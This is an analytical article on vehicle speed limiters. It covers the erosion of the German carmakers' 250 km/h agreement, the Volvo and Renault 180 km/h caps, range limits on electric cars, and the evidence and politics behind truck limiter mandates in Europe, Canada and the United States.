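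From the start, Porsche did not follow the limit, and its 911 Turbo could exceed 250 km/h in 1987. This did little to weaken the limit at first, because Porsche then built only sports cars, which few buyers would choose in place of a large saloon. If the other makers' restraint helped keep the autobahn free of a general speed limit, Porsche's customers benefited without Porsche giving up anything.

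The 250 km/h limit became a problem when cheaper Porsches could overtake more expensive and more powerful cars at their limiters. By the mid-2000s the six-cylinder Boxster, with 239 horsepower, could reach 256 km/h, according to European Rubber Journal. A car that is 6 km/h faster gains only 100 metres in a minute, but people who had paid for the most powerful model cared about which cars could pass them on the autobahn. One German executive called the situation "ridiculous" and said his company had to respond to its customers.

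Some customers had already removed the limit themselves. Arne Behlmer, an analyst at the forecasting firm CSM, told Automotive News Europe that the limit had "existed only on paper for years" because many buyers replaced the engine chips in their new cars. He gave no count, so "many" is hard to check. The Truth About Cars describes a modified BMW M5 that passed the writer's Volkswagen at more than 180 mph (290 km/h) while the Volkswagen was at its limiter. Tuners earned money from such cars by selling speed that the carmakers had engineered and then withheld.

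Mercedes made its exception through AMG, its performance division. AMG customers could ask for a limit of 280 km/h, or 300 km/h on supercharged and turbocharged models, while ordinary Mercedes cars stayed at 250. The Maybach 57S, a luxury car, was limited to 275. BMW prepared a similar exception for its M cars, and its board member Burkhard Göschel emphasised that M GmbH, which produced them, was a separate company. The Japanese makers had similarly exempted their in-house tuning divisions from the 280 PS agreement. A separate division let the parent company say that its own cars still observed the limit while it profited from selling cars that exceeded it.

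Audi moved more quietly, selling a few RS6 Plus cars with a 280 km/h limit as a test. European Rubber Journal adds that "no public discussion took place". Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, had also accepted the 250 km/h limit and planned to drop it, but an executive said Lexus was waiting for Audi "to make the leap".

Lexus's hesitation suggests that firms do not always want to be the first to break a cap. The first maker to sell a faster saloon could win some customers, but it would attract most of the criticism from politicians and newspapers. Later makers could offer the same speed with less risk. This gave each firm a reason to wait for another, or to break the limit in a small series without announcing it, as Audi did. After Audi's test caused no dispute, the risk must have looked smaller.

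The report on these plans dates from about July 2005. On 16 July, the forum post *250km/h speed limiter is history?* (cidair, 2005) repeated a Swedish newspaper's story that BMW, Audi and Lexus had met and agreed to drop the limiter together. That story is third-hand, and it conflicts with the account that Lexus was waiting for Audi. Evo's *Speed limiters to go?* compared the possible end of the limit with Japan's then-recent decision to drop its 280 PS agreement.

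The German makers did not drop the limit after all. Audi's mid-engined sports car, which the trade report called the R9 but Audi sold as the R8, did exceed 300 km/h. BMW raised the limit on its M cars for buyers who paid extra. Lexus had said its next large saloon, the LS, would have no limiter, but the car that arrived in 2006 was still limited to 250 km/h.

### A higher limit as a paid option

In 2026, ordinary German cars still have the 250 km/h limit. Cars-Data, a database of specifications, lists 300 variants of BMW's 7 Series, including plug-in hybrids and diesels from the 2022 range, with top speeds from 190 to 250 km/h. Some of these cars could not exceed 250 km/h anyway, but the strongest are clearly being limited, since BMW was already limiting a 445 PS car to that speed twenty years earlier.

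Buyers of performance models can usually pay to raise the limit. The current BMW M2 is limited to 155 mph (250 km/h) as standard, and Jalopnik reports that the M Driver's Package raises this to 177 mph (285 km/h). In the United States, BMW has charged $2,500 for the package, which includes a day of driver training. The extra 35 km/h can't be used legally on American roads, so buyers there presumably pay for the training, for track use, or for the higher number itself. Independent tuners charge a few hundred dollars to change the limit in software, according to Jalopnik.

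Other makers have sold the higher limit together with more equipment. Thapar describes a package for an earlier Audi RS7 that cost 2.6 million rupees in India and came with a top speed of 305 km/h, and an AMG Driver's Package that raised the Mercedes E63 S's limit from 250 to 300 km/h. The high prices may reduce the number of drivers who can exceed 250 km/h, and Thapar thinks they were partly meant to. Profit explains them at least as well, since European Rubber Journal noted that such cars sold in small numbers at high margins.

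The standard limit now helps the makers earn that margin. If every M2 left the factory with a top speed of 285 km/h, BMW could not charge separately for the higher speed. It would also have to fit faster tyres to every car, including those whose owners never exceed 200 km/h. The standard limit would therefore be worth keeping even without political pressure over autobahn speeds.

### Did restraint keep the autobahn free of a general limit?

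Germany still has no general speed limit on its motorways. *Autobahn-Tempolimit* (April 2026), a position paper by ADAC, the country's largest motoring club, describes the issue as still controversial. Permanent limits apply to just over a quarter of the network. Elsewhere the government recommends 130 km/h, but drivers may go faster.

The autobahn has no general speed limit, but it is very doubtful that the carmakers' 250 km/h limit is the reason. Their agreement is usually read as an attempt to pre-empt a general limit, and Jalopnik credits it with keeping the autobahn unrestricted.

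West Germany had resisted a general speed limit well before 1987. During the oil crisis, a 100 km/h limit applied from November 1973 to March 1974. Motor1's *Speed limit in Germany* reports that the federal government wanted to extend it, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, opposed this. ADAC campaigned against the limit with a slogan about free roads for free citizens. In the mid-1980s the government ran a large trial of 100 km/h on stretches of autobahn, then decided against a general limit. A Social Democrat told the Bundestag in 1987 that accidents on those stretches had fallen by 23.2 per cent.

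Warnke's speech in that debate is good evidence of the government's reasons. He argued that a general limit would not have prevented the accidents that had alarmed the public, such as pile-ups in fog and crashes by young people driving home from discos. He wanted more police checks, local limits and better driver education. Although BMW had already presented the 750i, he did not mention any restraint by carmakers, and his argument did not depend on it.

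The carmakers' 250 km/h limit was also far too high to give supporters of a general limit any reason to accept it as a substitute. The Greens wanted 100 km/h and the Commission 120. DW's *Germany's Autobahn* (2024) reports a German Economic Institute analysis that found 77 per cent of people on German motorways drive below 130 km/h. Only a very small share of the rest can ever have reached 250.

Later politics supports the same conclusion. Motor1 notes that supporters of a general speed limit were briefly in the majority in the early 1990s. Green members of parliament raised the matter again in *Allgemeines Tempolimit* (1991), a set of written questions in the Bundestag, and the government replied that it had regularly monitored accident trends. If the carmakers' restraint ever helped them, it was probably in these years, when their 250 km/h limit was intact and public opinion was against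 them. But no minister is known to have cited that restraint as a reason.

The erosion of the limit is a rough test of whether restraint had been holding back a law. If it had, the pressure for a law should have succeeded once the makers began to sell saloons that could reach 300 km/h. It did not, even though the Greens were in government from 1998 to 2005, while the exceptions began, and again from 2021. On 17 October 2019 the Bundestag considered their proposal for a general limit of 130 km/h and, according to Thapar, rejected it.

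Coalition bargaining explains the more recent outcome better. In 2021 the liberal Free Democrats secured an agreement with the Social Democrats and Greens that ruled out a general speed limit. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2022) records that the transport committee recommended rejecting a Left Party proposal for a 130 km/h limit. The Greens voted with the majority, although they had proposed the same policy three years earlier. Motor1 reports that a 2023 ADAC survey found 54 per cent in favour of a general limit and 41 per cent against, but the coalition kept its position.

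Besides limiting their own cars, the carmakers lobbied against a general speed limit. *Beibehaltung der Richtgeschwindigkeit auf Bundesautobahnen* (Lobbyregister des Bundestages, 2024), an entry in parliament's register of lobbying, shows their association, the VDA, arguing for the recommended speed instead. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz's parent company, explained the commercial interest in *German elections could put a speed limit on the sacred Autobahn* (Hetzner, 2021). He said customers around the world think German cars must be better built to withstand high speeds, and he called this a psychological "stamp of approval". Axel Schmidt of the consultancy Accenture disagreed that a limit would hurt sales, because German premium cars sell well in countries that already have one.

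Claims that the 250 km/h limit saved many lives are even weaker. Thapar says it played an "integral part" in road safety and cites a fall in annual deaths from 13,041 in 1980 to 3,275 in 2018. But deaths had already fallen sharply before the 750i, from 19,200 in 1970 to about 8,300 in 1985, according to figures a conservative member gave the Bundestag. Only about a tenth of German road deaths occur on motorways, according to Motor1, and the limit could affect only the few crashes in which a car would otherwise have exceeded 250 km/h.

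By contrast, a general speed limit could prevent up to 140 deaths a year, according to a Der Spiegel calculation cited by Fortune (2020). That is a large number compared with the 317 autobahn deaths in 2020, although ADAC disputes that international comparisons show motorways without speed limits to be more dangerous.

### Volvo, Renault and Dacia

Volvo announced in March 2019 that it would limit its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), and the limit took effect the following spring. Until then its quickest models had a top speed of 250 km/h, like their German rivals. Volvo's stated aim, quoted by Thapar, was "to help close the remaining gap to zero serious injuries and fatalities", and Hetzner reports that it also wanted to send a strong signal about the dangers of speeding. Volvo also introduced the Care Key, which lets an owner set a lower limit before lending the car, for example to a new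 driver.

Volvo's announcement did not start a trend among German makers, whose managers were bemused, according to Hetzner. Volvo had less to lose from a low limit than BMW would have. It has sold its cars on safety for decades, so the limit supports its reputation, whereas a 180 km/h limit on BMW's M5 would remove one of the reasons to buy the car. Drivers in most countries can't legally exceed 130 or 140 km/h anyway, so Germany was the one large market where they would notice the loss.

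Volvo's sales show no sign of serious damage from its speed limit, but they can't prove there was none. Volvo sold about 705,000 cars worldwide in 2019, the last full year before the limit, about 763,000 in 2024 and about 710,000 in 2025. The pandemic, parts shortages, tariffs and new electric models all affected those totals, and any effect of the limit would be too small to separate from theirs. A fairer test would track German buyers of Volvo's most powerful cars, but no known study has done this.

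Evidence on safety is just as thin. Håkan Samuelsson, then Volvo's chief executive, conceded in 2019 that a limit was no cure-all. Volvos make up somewhat more than 1 per cent of the cars in Germany. If they accounted for a similar share of the 317 autobahn deaths in 2020, that would be about four deaths a year, only some of them involving a car travelling above 180 km/h. Any reduction in so few deaths would be almost impossible to detect. The limit might still influence drivers or other makers as a signal, but nobody appears to have measured that either.

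Renault Group followed in April 2021 with a limit of 180 km/h for its Renault and Dacia brands, beginning with the electric Mégane of 2022. It also cited safety, noting that speed plays a part in about a third of fatal accidents. That figure is a poor argument for a limit of 180 km/h, because most of those accidents happen on ordinary roads, where a driver can be going dangerously fast at 90 km/h and the limiter never engages.

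Dacia, which builds some of Europe's cheapest cars, gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Many of its models could barely reach 180 km/h, and the small electric Spring tops out at 125. The Dacia Sandero became Europe's best-selling car in 2024, so the limit clearly didn't drive buyers away, but most of them probably never noticed it.

Cars on sale in 2026 still have both limits. Volvo's electric EX60, presented that January, has a top speed of 180 km/h. So does the 300 PS version of the Renault Rafale, which has more power than the M5 that reached 245 km/h in 1984. Dacia's largest model, the Bigster, also tops out at 180 km/h.

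Neither group has applied the limit to everything it sells or is closely connected with. Polestar, an electric brand that grew out of Volvo's performance division, sells cars that exceed 200 km/h. Renault exempted its sports brand Alpine, and in 2025 it announced an exception under its own name, the Renault 5 Turbo 3E, an electric car that can reach 270 km/h on a circuit. Renault plans to build only 1,980. These exceptions resemble the early ones at Mercedes and Audi, and they let a company keep a low limit on family cars without losing customers who want speed.

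One maker can evidently hold a limit alone when its customers do not much want what it gives up. Volvo's limit also does not depend on other makers keeping to an agreement, so a faster car from BMW breaks no agreement and gives Volvo no new reason to abandon the limit. But such a limit restrains only cars whose buyers were unlikely to drive very fast, since a driver who wants 250 km/h can still buy an Audi.

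### Why a low top speed costs an electric car's maker less

Hetzner reports that Volkswagen limited the basic version of its electric ID.4 to 160 km/h to conserve range, and the sportier GTX to 180 km/h. BMW's electric iX3 of 2025 stops at 210 km/h, well below the 250 km/h that BMW allows its fast petrol saloons. These limits can be explained without an agreement between carmakers, because driving at high speed drains an electric car's battery unusually fast.

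The energy a car needs per kilometre to overcome air resistance rises with the square of its speed. The following estimate is for a family car with a drag coefficient of 0.28, a frontal area of 2.5 square metres, a mass of 2.1 tonnes and a 77 kWh battery. It includes tyre resistance but not losses in the motor and battery, so real ranges would be shorter.

| Steady speed | Energy per 100 km | Range on a full battery |
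|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 21 kWh | about 370 km |
| 160 km/h | 29 kWh | about 270 km |
| 180 km/h | 35 kWh | about 220 km |
| 250 km/h | 62 kWh | about 125 km |

At 250 km/h the driver would empty the battery in half an hour. A petrol car also uses far more fuel at that speed, but the driver can refill it in minutes. Even after the engine's heavy losses, its tank supplies several times as much energy as the battery. Few electric-car drivers would give up so much range for speed, and a maker that limits their speed may avoid some complaints.

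The limiter does not improve a car's advertised range, because the official European test never goes much above 130 km/h. A low top speed can help through the gearing, though. Most electric cars have a single gear, so the motor's top speed also limits the car's. Gearing the same motor for 250 km/h instead of 160 reduces the turning force at the wheels by 36 per cent. To recover the lost acceleration, the maker needs a stronger or faster-spinning motor, or a second gear like the one in Porsche's electric Taycan. Sustained high speed also heats the battery and motor, which then need more cooling.

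Oliver Hoffmann, then Audi's head of technical development, told Hetzner in 2021 that electric cars would end the autobahn dispute because fewer people would want to drive at very high speeds. This seems to be happening with ordinary cars, but makers still use speed to attract attention. In September 2025, an electric sports car from BYD's Yangwang brand reached 496 km/h on a German test track.

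## Why are truck speed limiters compulsory in Europe and parts of Canada but not in the United States?

The EU, Ontario and Quebec require speed limiters on heavy trucks, set close to the legal limit for trucks on their motorways. Many American states let trucks drive at 70 mph (113 km/h) or more, so a federal limiter at 65 mph would also have slowed drivers who were obeying the law. In 2006 large American fleets, most of which already limited their own trucks, asked for a mandate. Owner-drivers, who typically earn by the mile, opposed it for almost two decades, and the federal government withdrew the proposal in July 2025.

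| Place | Vehicles | Set speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Trucks over 12 tonnes, later all over 3.5 tonnes | 90 km/h | In force since 1994, extended from 2005 |
| Australia | Trucks over 12 tonnes | 100 km/h | Introduced in 1990 |
| Ontario and Quebec | Trucks of 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes) or more, from model year 1995 | 105 km/h (65 mph) | In force since January 2009 |
| United States | New vehicles over 26,000 pounds | 60, 65 or 68 mph (97, 105 or 109 km/h) | Proposed in 2016, withdrawn in 2025 |

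### Europe's 90 km/h limit

The EU started with the heaviest vehicles. A 1992 directive of the Council of the European Communities required limiters on new trucks over 12 tonnes from January 1994. Existing trucks registered since 1988 needed one by January 1995 if they crossed borders, or by January 1996 if they operated only within their own country. Only workshops approved by a member state may install the device. Military and emergency vehicles are exempt, and a country may set a lower speed for its own trucks that carry dangerous goods. Heavy buses must also have limiters, set to 100 km/h.

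The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) extended the rule to all trucks over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses, beginning in 2005. Its recitals state that limiters on the heaviest vehicles had already improved road safety, but there was little evidence for this. A European Commission official confirmed in 2007 that nobody had studied the safety effect across the EU, according to *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US government.

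The Commission later paid for an evaluation, Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013). The governments of 63 per cent of member states answered its survey. All applied the required speeds and regularly checked vehicles, mostly at the roadside, in the yearly roadworthiness test, or both. Eighty-two per cent of these governments wanted to keep the truck limit as it was, 6 per cent wanted to lower it and none wanted to raise it.

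The people interviewed for the evaluation did not regard fraud as a problem, though some of them were responsible for the checks. A 2006 report by the OECD and Europe's transport ministers, which Hanowski and colleagues summarise, called illegal modification a continuing problem. Sweden's transport administration also told the evaluators that some hauliers had made law-breaking part of their business plan. It wanted smaller technical tolerances in the limiters to make competition fairer.

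Neither report includes a count of altered limiters in Europe, but in 2006 Australia's National Transport Commission estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of limiters on Australian trucks had been tampered with, and that full compliance would reduce large-truck crashes by 29 per cent. The 29 per cent figure is hard to believe if it refers only to tampering. Even if 30 per cent of limiters had been altered, nearly all of those trucks' crashes would have to be prevented, unless those trucks crashed far more often than others.

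Australia responded by making other firms in the supply chain liable as well as the driver. A customer whose delivery schedule forces a driver to speed can be prosecuted, and a court can fine a company up to 50,000 Australian dollars plus three times the estimated commercial benefit of the offence. The second part matters more for competition, because it can take away whatever the company gained by delivering faster.

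British traffic counts suggest that most European limiters work, but only on fast roads. Very few heavy trucks exceeded their 60 mph limit on motorways, as expected with limiters set at 90 km/h (56 mph). But 82 per cent exceeded their 50 mph limit on rural dual carriageways, and nearly 75 per cent exceeded their 40 mph limit on single carriageways. A limiter fixed at 56 mph does not stop a truck from breaking these lower limits.

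The rule also gives hauliers a reason to use vans, because vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes need no limiter. The campaign group Transport & Environment told the evaluators that the number of vans grew by 60 per cent between 1995 and 2010, while light trucks grew by 25 per cent. Vans were also exempt from rules on driving hours, road charges and special licences, so the limiter can't explain the whole difference.

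A heavy battery can push an electric van over the 3.5-tonne threshold for limiters even though it carries no more than a diesel van. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would exempt electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes from the limiter rule. The Commission argues that the cost of a limiter puts off small businesses, and that modern vans have newer safety aids, including intelligent speed assistance.

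### The 105 km/h rule in Ontario and Quebec

Canada's large trucking firms supported a mandate from the start. In 2006 the Canadian Trucking Alliance, which represented more than 4,500 companies, called for a national limit of 105 km/h on Canadian trucks and foreign trucks entering the country. Only Ontario and Quebec adopted a mandate. According to Overdrive's *Ontario court to hear challenge to speed limiter law*, their laws cover trucks of 26,000 pounds or more from model year 1995 onwards.

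The laws also apply to trucks from elsewhere. A truck bringing freight into either province must have its limiter set correctly or hand over its load at the border. Ontario can enforce its law by stopping American trucks at weigh stations, whereas Japan's carmakers had no way to impose their 280 PS agreement on Porsche.

Officers check the limiter by reading its setting from the engine computer, which the authorities expected to add two to five minutes to an inspection. For the first six months, officers mostly warned drivers instead of fining them. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents North American truckers who own their trucks, doubted that officers had the training and equipment to check limiters properly. There is no known count of altered limiters in the two provinces.

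In July 2009, just after the warning period ended, an Ontario officer ticketed truck driver Gene Michaud. The fine was $490, according to Today's Trucking's *Speed Limiter Debate Rolling Again in Ontario*. Michaud's limiter worked, but it was set to 109.4 km/h (68 mph), the maximum that American fleets had asked their own government to require.

Michaud, funded by OOIDA, argued that the law endangered him because he could not accelerate to avoid danger. A justice of the peace agreed in 2012 and acquitted him. A higher court overturned that decision in 2014, after Michaud's death, and his wife appealed in what had become a test case for the industry.

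The Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Michaud* (2015) upheld the law, although the judges accepted part of Michaud's argument. Section 7 of Canada's Charter of Rights protects "security of the person". Under a 2013 Supreme Court precedent, a law breaches that right if it leaves even one person in danger in even one situation. The judges found that the limiter did so because a driver at 105 km/h may occasionally need to go faster to avoid a collision. But section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights, and they held that the law's public benefits justified this one.

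York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015) describes this as the first case in which a court found a breach of section 7 justified in that way. The judges applied the precedent reluctantly and explained why it is a poor fit for safety rules. A seat-belt law could fail the same test, because a belt will occasionally trap someone in a burning car. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that limiters make roads more dangerous overall. The Supreme Court of Canada (2016) refused to hear a further appeal in May.

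### Why large American fleets asked for a mandate

In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), whose members include most of the big carriers, petitioned the US government to require limiters. It wanted manufacturers to set the limiters on new trucks to no more than 68 mph, and it wanted a ban on changing the setting. Road Safe America, a safety group, and several large carriers, including Schneider National, filed a similar petition.

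Many of these companies already limited their trucks. Surveys from 2007 and 2008 found that 60 to 63 per cent of fleets used limiters on at least some trucks, and Hanowski and colleagues estimated 75 to 80 per cent from their own enquiries. Larger carriers were more likely to use limiters and tended to set them to lower speeds. In one of the surveys, the average maximum speed was 69 mph.

The fleets limited their trucks mainly to save fuel, reduce tyre and brake wear, and prevent crashes. The equipment cost them almost nothing. An ATA official said in Transport Topics' *Safety Benefits, Fewer Crashes Confirmed in Federal Study of Truck Speed Limiters* that every truck built since 1992 already had a limiter, so a fleet only had to switch it on and choose a speed.

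A mandate at 68 mph would therefore have changed little for these fleets, but it would have slowed their competitors. A carrier with speed-limited trucks can lose an urgent load to an owner-driver who promises to arrive an hour earlier. It can also lose drivers. In a 2007 OOIDA survey, more than 80 per cent of the 3,422 members who replied said they would rather drive for a company that did not require a limiter. Under a mandate, drivers could not avoid limiters by changing companies.

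The fleets reported little trouble with recruitment. In a survey for the Transportation Research Board's *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations on Commercial Trucks and Buses*, 77 per cent saw limiters as neutral for hiring and keeping drivers, and almost 96 per cent saw no harm to productivity. Only 103 of about 1,500 companies replied, though, and those content with limiters may have been more willing to answer.

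The fleets may also have been sincere about safety, since many had already limited their own trucks. But not all large companies agreed. United Parcel Service was among those that later warned of congestion and dangerous differences in speed.

### What five miles per hour costs a driver

American rules let a trucker drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest. In that time a driver can cover 770 miles at a steady 70 mph but only 715 at 65 mph, which is 55 miles, or about 7 per cent, fewer. A company driver who earns 60 cents a mile would lose $33 a day at the lower speed, while the employer would keep the saving on fuel.

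An owner-driver pays for the fuel, so the savings from driving slower offset some of the lost revenue. Suppose the truck gets 6 miles to the gallon at 70 mph and 6.5 at 65, diesel costs $4 a gallon, and customers pay $2 a mile. At the lower speed, the day's revenue falls by $110 and the fuel bill by about $73. The driver is about $37 a day worse off, or roughly $9,000 over 250 days.

These are upper estimates, because few drivers can hold their top speed all day. A driver with six hours of open motorway loses 30 miles, and one who spends the afternoon waiting at a warehouse may lose nothing. The calculation also assumes that freight rates stay the same. If a mandate slowed every truck, freight capacity would fall and rates might rise a little, making up some of the drivers' loss.

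OOIDA's *Speed Limiters will Negatively Impact Safety* (2018) argues that drivers speed because carriers pay by the mile and pay little for time spent loading and unloading. A driver paid by the hour would have no reason to hurry. Hourly pay is a reasonable proposal, but it would suit company drivers better than owner-drivers, who sell deliveries to customers and would still gain by finishing sooner.

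A limiter can also lead drivers to speed on slower roads. In OOIDA's survey, more than 80 per cent of drivers admitted breaking the speed limit where it was lower than their limiter setting. In the Transportation Research Board's survey, 88 per cent of respondents thought drivers probably did this to make up time, although they generally blamed drivers' habits more than the device.

### The proposals of 2016 and 2022

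Two federal agencies handled the petitions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle manufacturers, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies. They published a joint proposal on 7 September 2016, ten years after the ATA petitioned them. It would have required manufacturers to fit and set a limiter on each new heavy vehicle, and companies working across state lines to maintain it for the vehicle's life.

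The agencies analysed limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph without choosing one and asked the public which was best. Few people answered, and those who did were split almost evenly. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025) gives an estimated annual cost of $209 million to $1.561 billion, depending on the speed. By the same estimates, a 65 mph limit would have saved 63 to 214 lives a year, which the agencies valued at $716 million to $2.4 billion. It would also have saved $848 million in fuel and emissions.

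The range for lives saved is wide because the agencies knew so little. They counted only the benefit of making crashes less severe, and could not estimate whether slower trucks would have more crashes or fewer. The true benefit would be higher if limiters also prevented crashes, but it could disappear if they caused enough new ones.

FMCSA tried again in May 2022, this time without NHTSA. It announced a plan to make trucking companies switch on the limiters in trucks that already had a suitable engine computer. This would have affected existing trucks at once, whereas the 2016 proposal required limiters only in new trucks. The agency planned to decide the speed later.

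By the deadline, FMCSA had received 15,638 comments, more than twice as many as the 2016 proposal received. About 300, or 2 per cent, expressed some support, while more than 15,000 included statements of opposition. The supporters included safety groups, the Truckload Carriers Association and the carrier C.R. England.

People who expect to lose income are more likely to write in, so the comments don't measure public opinion. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, surveyed car drivers in 2007, 64 per cent thought truck limiters set below 70 mph were necessary. But few of those drivers would have changed their vote over the issue, while it affected many truckers' livelihoods.

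The large fleets had also become less strict. The ATA proposed 68 mph in its petition and 65 mph in its 2009 safety policy, but later both it and Road Safe America argued for 70 mph on trucks with automatic emergency braking. A 70 mph limit would have made little difference to fleets that already stayed below it, and it would have weakened the case that the rule saved lives.

### How good is the evidence that limiters save lives?

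A truck's crash energy and braking distance both rise with the square of its speed, so both are 14 per cent smaller at 65 mph than at 70, and 25 per cent smaller than at 75. Nobody in the dispute seriously denies that a truck hits less hard at a lower speed.

Crash statistics suggest an even stronger effect. Researchers often use a "power model", in which the number of crashes is proportional to a power of the average traffic speed. In a review of 97 studies, Rune Elvik and colleagues estimated an exponent of 3.6 for fatal crashes. If average speed fell from 70 to 65 mph, fatal crashes would fall by about 23 per cent, since (65/70)^3.6 is roughly 0.77. However, that applies when all traffic slows down, and a truck limiter restricts only trucks.

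Limiters can influence only some truck crashes. The American Transportation Research Institute, a body linked to the ATA, found that speeding played a part in nearly 28 per cent of large-truck crashes, but that only 2.8 per cent involved exceeding the posted limit. In most of the others, the driver was going too fast for a bend, traffic or rain, and a 65 mph limiter would prevent few of these crashes. However, a limiter could make some crashes less severe in states where trucks may legally do 75 mph, and the 2.8 per cent excludes crashes at legal speeds above 65 mph.

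The best direct evidence comes from Hanowski and colleagues, who compared American fleets with and without active limiters. They collected crash records for 2007 to 2009 from 20 fleets, covering 15,866 crashes over about 138,000 truck-years (one truck operating for one year). Reviewers who did not know which fleets used limiters identified the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. These were crashes of relevant types, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead, on roads with a speed limit of at least 60 mph, and they made up 15 per cent of the total.

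| Crashes per 100 trucks a year, averaged across fleets | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes relevant to limiters | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The difference in relevant crashes was statistically significant, but the difference in all crashes was not. In a regression that allowed for differences between carriers, fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many relevant crashes as fleets with them. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.49, so the true difference could be small or very large.

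Fleets choose whether to use limiters, and careful companies may be more likely to use them. Hanowski and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their result, because a better safety culture should reduce crashes of every kind, and the fleets with limiters had no fewer crashes overall.

That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but different types of work could still produce the same pattern. If the fleets without limiters drove more on fast roads while the others spent more time in towns and depots, the first group would have more motorway crashes and fewer scrapes even if limiters made no difference. The researchers had no mileage figures, so they measured crashes per truck and could not test this properly. Their study makes it likely that limiters reduce high-speed crashes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

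Evidence from countries with mandates is even weaker. In Britain, the crash involvement rate of heavy trucks with limiters fell 26 per cent between 1993, when limiters became compulsory, and 2005. British officials thought limiters had played a significant part but acknowledged that other factors could have contributed. Vehicles, roads and enforcement also changed in those 12 years.

Transport & Mobility Leuven found no clear effect of speed limiters in Europe's speed or accident records, mainly because the data were poor. The evaluators therefore modelled the effect, using assumptions about how fast modern trucks would go without limiters. They estimated that the rule prevents 9 per cent of fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles and saves about 50 lives a year. They called these results indicative, and the figures depend heavily on the assumed speeds.

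Supporters of an American mandate often cite an evaluation by Ontario's transport ministry, which found that speed-related crashes in which the truck driver was at fault fell by 73 per cent after the rule took effect. A fall that large is encouraging, but the category is narrow, and the rule began during a recession, when trucks carried less freight. Police may also have become less likely to blame speed once they knew a truck had a limiter.

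### Do slower trucks cause crashes?

Opponents argue that limiters make crashes more likely by increasing the difference in speed between trucks and cars. If cars travel at 75 mph and trucks at 70, a limiter at 65 doubles the gap from 5 mph to 10. More cars then come up behind trucks and have to brake or change lanes. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association predicted more rear-end, sideswipe and slip-road collisions as a result.

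Part of this gap exists even without limiters. The American Transportation Research Institute measured 515 vehicles with a radar gun and found that, in a 75 mph zone, 92 per cent of the trucks obeyed the limit but only 45 per cent of the cars did. Limiters would slow the fastest trucks most and leave many others unaffected, so the average gap would grow by less than the simple example suggests. Limiters would also reduce differences in speed among trucks.

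Studies disagree on whether slow vehicles are dangerous. Some find that vehicles travelling much faster or much slower than surrounding traffic are more likely to crash. An Australian study of cars on rural roads found that those slower than average were less likely to be in a serious crash. Pierre Thiffault, who reviewed the literature for Canada's transport department, concluded that fast driving clearly raises risk, but that the evidence that slow driving does so is inconclusive. He wanted more research on what happens when speeding cars overtake speed-limited trucks.

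Whether limiters improve safety may depend on how busy the road is. Transport Canada simulated a motorway near Toronto with trucks limited to 105 km/h. Safety improved in 21 of 30 runs, and by an average of 16 per cent across all 30. In other simulations, limiters reduced safety when traffic exceeded about 1,250 vehicles per lane per hour, especially near slip roads, because drivers had less room to change lanes. The researchers noted that on real roads such heavy traffic often slows everyone below the limiter speed anyway.

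Trucks with limiters also take a long time to overtake each other. Suppose a truck at 90 km/h passes another at 88. Each is 16.5 metres long, and the passing driver leaves a gap of 30 metres before pulling out and after moving back in. The faster truck has to gain 93 metres at 2 km/h, which takes nearly three minutes and more than 4 kilometres of road. Sweden has restricted overtaking by trucks on some stretches, and Britain keeps heavy trucks out of the outside lane of motorways. Countries can deal with this problem without giving up limiters, but it is a drawback for other drivers.

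Limiters probably reduce deaths on fast, open roads, where the benefit of lower crash energy is most certain. On crowded roads with many junctions, they could reduce or increase deaths. None of the studies shows that differences in speed cancel the overall benefit, but the American agencies could not show with figures that they don't.

### Why the agencies withdrew the proposal

On 24 July 2025 FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew both the 2016 proposal and the 2022 notice. They gave eight reasons, several of which concerned missing evidence. The agencies could not tell whether limiters would cause a net increase in crashes. They had no good figures for delays to other drivers, or for losses in trades such as farming where deliveries are urgent. They also worried that companies would put more trucks on the road because each truck would cover less distance in a day.

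These gaps were real, but most were already known. The agencies had recognised the uncertainty over crash numbers in 2016, and they said the 2022 comments raised largely the same issues as earlier ones. They still had not found the data to resolve those issues.

A newer argument against the rule was that limiters would save fewer lives than estimated, because the agencies expected automatic emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes. This is a fair criticism of the 2016 estimate, but a weaker reason to abandon the rule. Emergency braking works better from a lower speed, so the two measures can complement each other. Fewer than half of new heavy trucks also had the system in 2020.

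The agencies also cited the burden on business. They had estimated that the rule could put small owner-operators at a disadvantage and cut their profits in some cases. OOIDA similarly objected that slower trucks would reduce drivers' incomes. A presidential order required the agencies to choose the least burdensome way of reaching their goal, and they thought crash-avoidance technology might be a better way than speed limiters.

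The remaining two reasons concerned federal power. Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995, and opponents argued that a compulsory limiter would bring it back for trucks. The agencies accepted that the rule could be viewed as conflicting with federal law. They also noted that more than half of the states had posted limits on rural interstates above 68 mph, the highest speed the agencies had proposed. Trucks with working limiters could not reach 75 mph even where a state allowed it.

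Europe had much less of this problem. The 1992 directive lets each country set its own speed limits, and in about half of EU countries the limit for trucks was already below 90 km/h when Transport & Environment gave its views to the evaluators. In Ontario, the top speed limit was 100 km/h when the limiter became compulsory at 105. The limiters in these places mostly prevented speeds that were already illegal, whereas an American limiter at 65 mph would have prevented speeds that many states had deliberately made legal.

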